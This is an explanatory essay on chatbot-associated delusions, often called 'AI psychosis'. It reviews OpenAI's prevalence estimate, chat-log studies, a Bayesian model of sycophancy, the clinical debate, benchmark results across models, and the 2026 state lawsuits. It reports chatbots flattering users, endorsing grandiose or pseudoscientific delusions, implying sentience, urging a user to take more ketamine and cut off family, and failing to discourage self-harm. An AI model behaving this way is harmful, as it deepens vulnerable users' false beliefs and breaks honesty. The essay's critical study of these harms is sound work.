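When the r/accelerate moderator guessed that "at least tens of thousands" of people were affected, only the companies that run chatbots had the data to check. Five months later, on October 27, 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* multiplied the share of users by ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users and got about 560,000 people.

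OpenAI's figure of 560,000 is well above the moderator's guess of tens of thousands, but OpenAI was counting something different. The moderator meant people whom chatbots had convinced that they were demigods or had awakened one. OpenAI counted users with signs of psychosis or mania from any cause, including users who were ill long before they used ChatGPT. If a chatbot had fed the delusions of one in 28 of them, the total would be 20,000 and the moderator's guess would be about right, but OpenAI gave no such breakdown. Its figure may also leave out many people like those on r/accelerate, because it covers emergencies, and OpenAI classes an isolated delusion as a less severe signal.

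The 560,000 people do not have diagnoses either. OpenAI acknowledges that its system flags some people wrongly, and when a condition is rare, wrong flags can outnumber correct ones. Suppose one user in 10,000 is in such a state, and a detector catches all of them but also flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 100 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so about one flag in eleven would be correct. OpenAI did not publish an error rate with its estimate.

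The figure also cannot show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. That would require knowing what share of similar people show such signs in a week without using a chatbot. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, more than four times OpenAI's share. Most people with schizophrenia would not reveal it to ChatGPT in a particular week, but among 800 million users some would, even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's mind. A rise in the share after a model became more flattering would be evidence of an effect, but OpenAI published only one estimate. *Playing with the dials of belief* calls delusions of this kind "presumably infrequent" but describes this judgment as provisional because there are no epidemiological studies.

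### Whether chatbots deepen delusions

The claim that LLMs are "ego-reinforcing" has held up better. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some of the logs came through the Human Line. The researchers defined 28 behaviors and had an LLM look for them in every message. On a sample of 560 messages, the LLM agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time.

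The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Nine of the 19 logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved AI sentience. These themes resemble the "incredible discovery" and the newly created god on the moderator's list. The beliefs also seemed to reinforce each other. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages.

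The study's headline figure for sycophancy needs more caution. The researchers put it at more than 70% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80% in another. They also count "reflective summaries" as sycophancy, though good tutors and therapists also restate what someone has said. They left out logs that showed no delusions and had no comparison group of ordinary users. Their results therefore describe how chatbots behave in conversations that have already gone wrong, but not how often conversations go wrong or whether a blunter chatbot would have prevented it.

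Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model to study the question of cause in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They simulated a user who wants to know whether a claim is true and revises her confidence exactly as probability theory prescribes. In each round she states an opinion, and the chatbot draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth, and reports on one. With probability π, the chatbot gives whatever report best supports her stated opinion, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it honestly reports a piece chosen at random.

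The user starts out undecided and assumes that the chatbot is always honest. Each report for the false answer therefore multiplies the odds she gives it by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each report against it divides them by 1.5. Being 99% sure of the false answer requires odds of 99 to 1. She passes that point once the reports for it outnumber those against it by 12, because 1.5 to the 12th power is about 130. An honest chatbot hardly ever produces such a lead, but a sycophantic one can, because the surer she gets, the more often she voices the false answer and the more often the chatbot backs it.

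The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every level of sycophancy (π). The share of users who became 99% sure of the false answer rose from almost zero at π = 0 to half at π = 1. Even at π = 0.1, the share was significantly higher than with the honest chatbot.

Forbidding the chatbot to lie reduced the problem without ending it, because a truthful chatbot can still choose what to mention. If a randomly chosen piece of evidence favors the false answer 40% of the time, a chatbot with two pieces to choose from will have at least one that does 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly, which suggests that a warning like the moderator's, that chatbots flatter, may not be enough.

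The model shows that flattery can mislead even a person whose reasoning is flawless. But the simulated user has nobody else to ask, and being 99% sure of something false is not psychosis. Users in the model who lean toward the truth also become surer of it.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes an experiment by Yeung and colleagues in which simulated users expressed increasingly delusional thoughts to several chatbots. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and did so more when the user only hinted at the belief. People with grandiose theories of physics often present them this way, by asking for help with some equations. Because the conversations were scripted, the experiment measured how the chatbots responded, not how they affect people.

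### Who gets drawn in

The moderator blamed "unstable and narcissistic personalities". Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, discusses chatbot-fueled delusions in a 2026 paper in *The Lancet Psychiatry*. Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking* quotes his view that chatbots may confirm or strengthen delusions and grandiose ideas, "particularly in users already vulnerable to psychosis". That supports the moderator's idea that the chatbot makes an existing weakness worse, though Morrin refers to vulnerability to psychosis rather than narcissism.

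Morrin's evidence can't settle who is at risk. He analyzed 20 media reports, according to digit.fyi, and the press may exaggerate how often healthy people are affected, because a breakdown in someone with no psychiatric history makes a better story than a relapse in a longtime patient. Reporters also rarely see medical records, and relatives may not know about earlier episodes. Lawsuits have the same bias, because it helps a plaintiff who wants to blame the chatbot if the user had no earlier mental health problems. Seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025 alleged suicides and delusions even in such people, as Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI Faces 7 Lawsuits Claiming ChatGPT Drove People to Suicide, Delusions* (2025) reported.

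Allan Brooks, the Toronto recruiter who helped found the Human Line, does not fit the moderator's description well. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether his mathematical ideas were real. Someone simply in love with his own genius would have had little reason to keep asking. Brooks's mistake was to treat the chatbot's answers as separate checks, when its tendency to agree with him influenced them all. Chandra and colleagues note that he came to suspect ChatGPT was sycophantic but continued anyway.

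Brooks gave up his belief after Gemini contradicted it, so it is debatable whether he ever had a delusion in the strict sense. Some of the users r/accelerate banned may likewise have been badly misinformed by a source they trusted but still open to correction.

The case of Eugene Torres, an accountant, is harder to interpret because it also involved ketamine. He had no history of mental illness, according to Chandra and colleagues, but within weeks of using a chatbot for office tasks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Ketamine can produce feelings of unreality, so the drug and the chatbot may each have made the other's effect worse. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 case report, has a similar combination in its title.

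### Cause, amplifier or theme

Clinicians disagree about what the chatbot contributes. In 2025 Østergaard was "quite certain" that chatbots were a cause, but *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) states that no reported case has established a causal relationship. Most of the published cases include no structured psychiatric assessment and no follow-up, so it is often impossible to tell whether the chatbot triggered the delusion, amplified it or merely became part of an illness that was already developing.

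The last possibility has precedents. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have always worked books, films, music and new technology into their delusions. As early as 1919, psychiatric literature described patients who believed an "influencing machine" was controlling them. On this view, someone who would once have believed the television was sending them messages now believes ChatGPT is, and the number of people who fall ill stays the same.

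Unlike a television, however, a chatbot can praise a user's particular theory and help extend it at any hour. Carlbring and Andersson accept that LLMs may reinforce psychotic thinking through sycophancy, so their disagreement with Østergaard is mostly about how new the danger is. The chat logs also count against the idea that chatbots supply only the theme of a delusion, since in most of them the chatbot added claims of its own.

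John Torous, who directs a hospital's digital psychiatry division, doubts that the press has described the typical patient. In *What to make of AI psychosis*, he says that what emergency departments and clinics see "seems very different". He and two co-authors sort cases by AI's role, such as catalyst or amplifier. Both he and the journalists could be right about the people they meet. Hospitals see people ill enough to need treatment, while reporters tend to hear from people who have recovered or from their families. Someone like Brooks could go through the experience without entering a psychiatric ward.

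If chatbots amplify delusions, making them less flattering could stop some users from getting to the point of leaving a marriage or a job. If chatbots only supply the theme of a delusion, the change will affect what ill people believe and little else.

The term "AI psychosis" implies that AI is the cause and that the result is psychosis, and critics object to one or both of these implications. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses "AI-associated psychosis", which describes a connection without claiming that AI caused the psychosis. *Playing with the dials of belief* uses "AI-associated delusions", because many of the people affected show no other symptoms of a psychotic disorder. The second term fits r/accelerate's users best, because moderators could have seen only their beliefs.

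### What companies changed

The moderator's complaint that chatbots too readily tell users they are demigods is the easiest claim to test, because researchers can count how often a model does it. OpenAI says it worked with more than 170 clinicians on the October 2025 update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The company instructed its models to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress, began moving sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks.

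OpenAI's automated graders rated the updated model's behavior acceptable in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. The first result is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI chose the conversations, defined acceptable behavior and built the graders. The clinicians' ratings are a better check, though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Its predecessor's 27% score also shows that OpenAI's newest model was still failing most of these conversations months after the company withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update.

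Outside researchers have since tested several companies' models on the same material. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts from the real chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions. The researchers gave each model a conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply and used GPT-5.1 to judge the result. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each of three behaviors, out of the 16 measured.

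| Model | Endorses a delusion | Attributes grand significance | Claims or implies sentience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chats | 85.4 | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 13.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 22.3 | 27.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 33.3 | 50.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 66.2 |

The top row is a misleading baseline because the researchers picked excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly. Almost any second attempt would look better, and GPT-4o itself scored far lower when they tested it again. It is fairer to compare the newer models with that second GPT-4o result. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, a very large improvement, while Grok 4.20 did so more often than GPT-4o. Whether a chatbot will go along with a user's delusion therefore depends heavily on the model.

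GPT-5.4 still brought up themes such as awakening and consciousness in 41.1% of replies to the excerpts chosen for that behavior. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, it failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time when the researchers added 350 more of the earlier messages before the excerpt. The accumulated text influences the model's replies, and a similar but milder effect could explain Drake's stuck chat session. People in these episodes often write thousands of messages, so tests on short conversations will tend to make the model look safer than it is.

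The test was also limited because each model wrote only single replies inside a conversation that another chatbot had already led astray, so the test didn't show whether that model would have let the conversation get that far. The excerpts also lacked the memory features of a real product, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both released newer models since then. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes a different kind of fix that may also help. Its system scores how delusional a user's language has become and adjusts the chatbot's replies accordingly, which substantially weakened the escalation.

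### The states' lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. They coordinated but filed separately in their own state courts, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Florida had sued in June, and California followed in November with a suit accusing the company of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

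The eight states suing OpenAI make a complaint much like the moderator's, but they blame the company's design choices, while the moderator also blamed the users. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say ChatGPT can reinforce delusional thinking, gives dangerous medical advice and has encouraged some users to harm themselves or others. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders forcing OpenAI to change the product.

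The courts have yet to test these allegations. The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, and their central claim is that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe while knowing of the risks. They may not have to resolve the question that divides the clinicians, because a company can mislead its customers about a danger even if nobody can prove that the danger caused a particular person's illness.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rival products lack. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes the statement, in which the company concedes that no system can be perfect, promises more safeguards and asks for industry-wide rules. The company lists parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections. Only the break reminders would have had any effect for an adult like Brooks.
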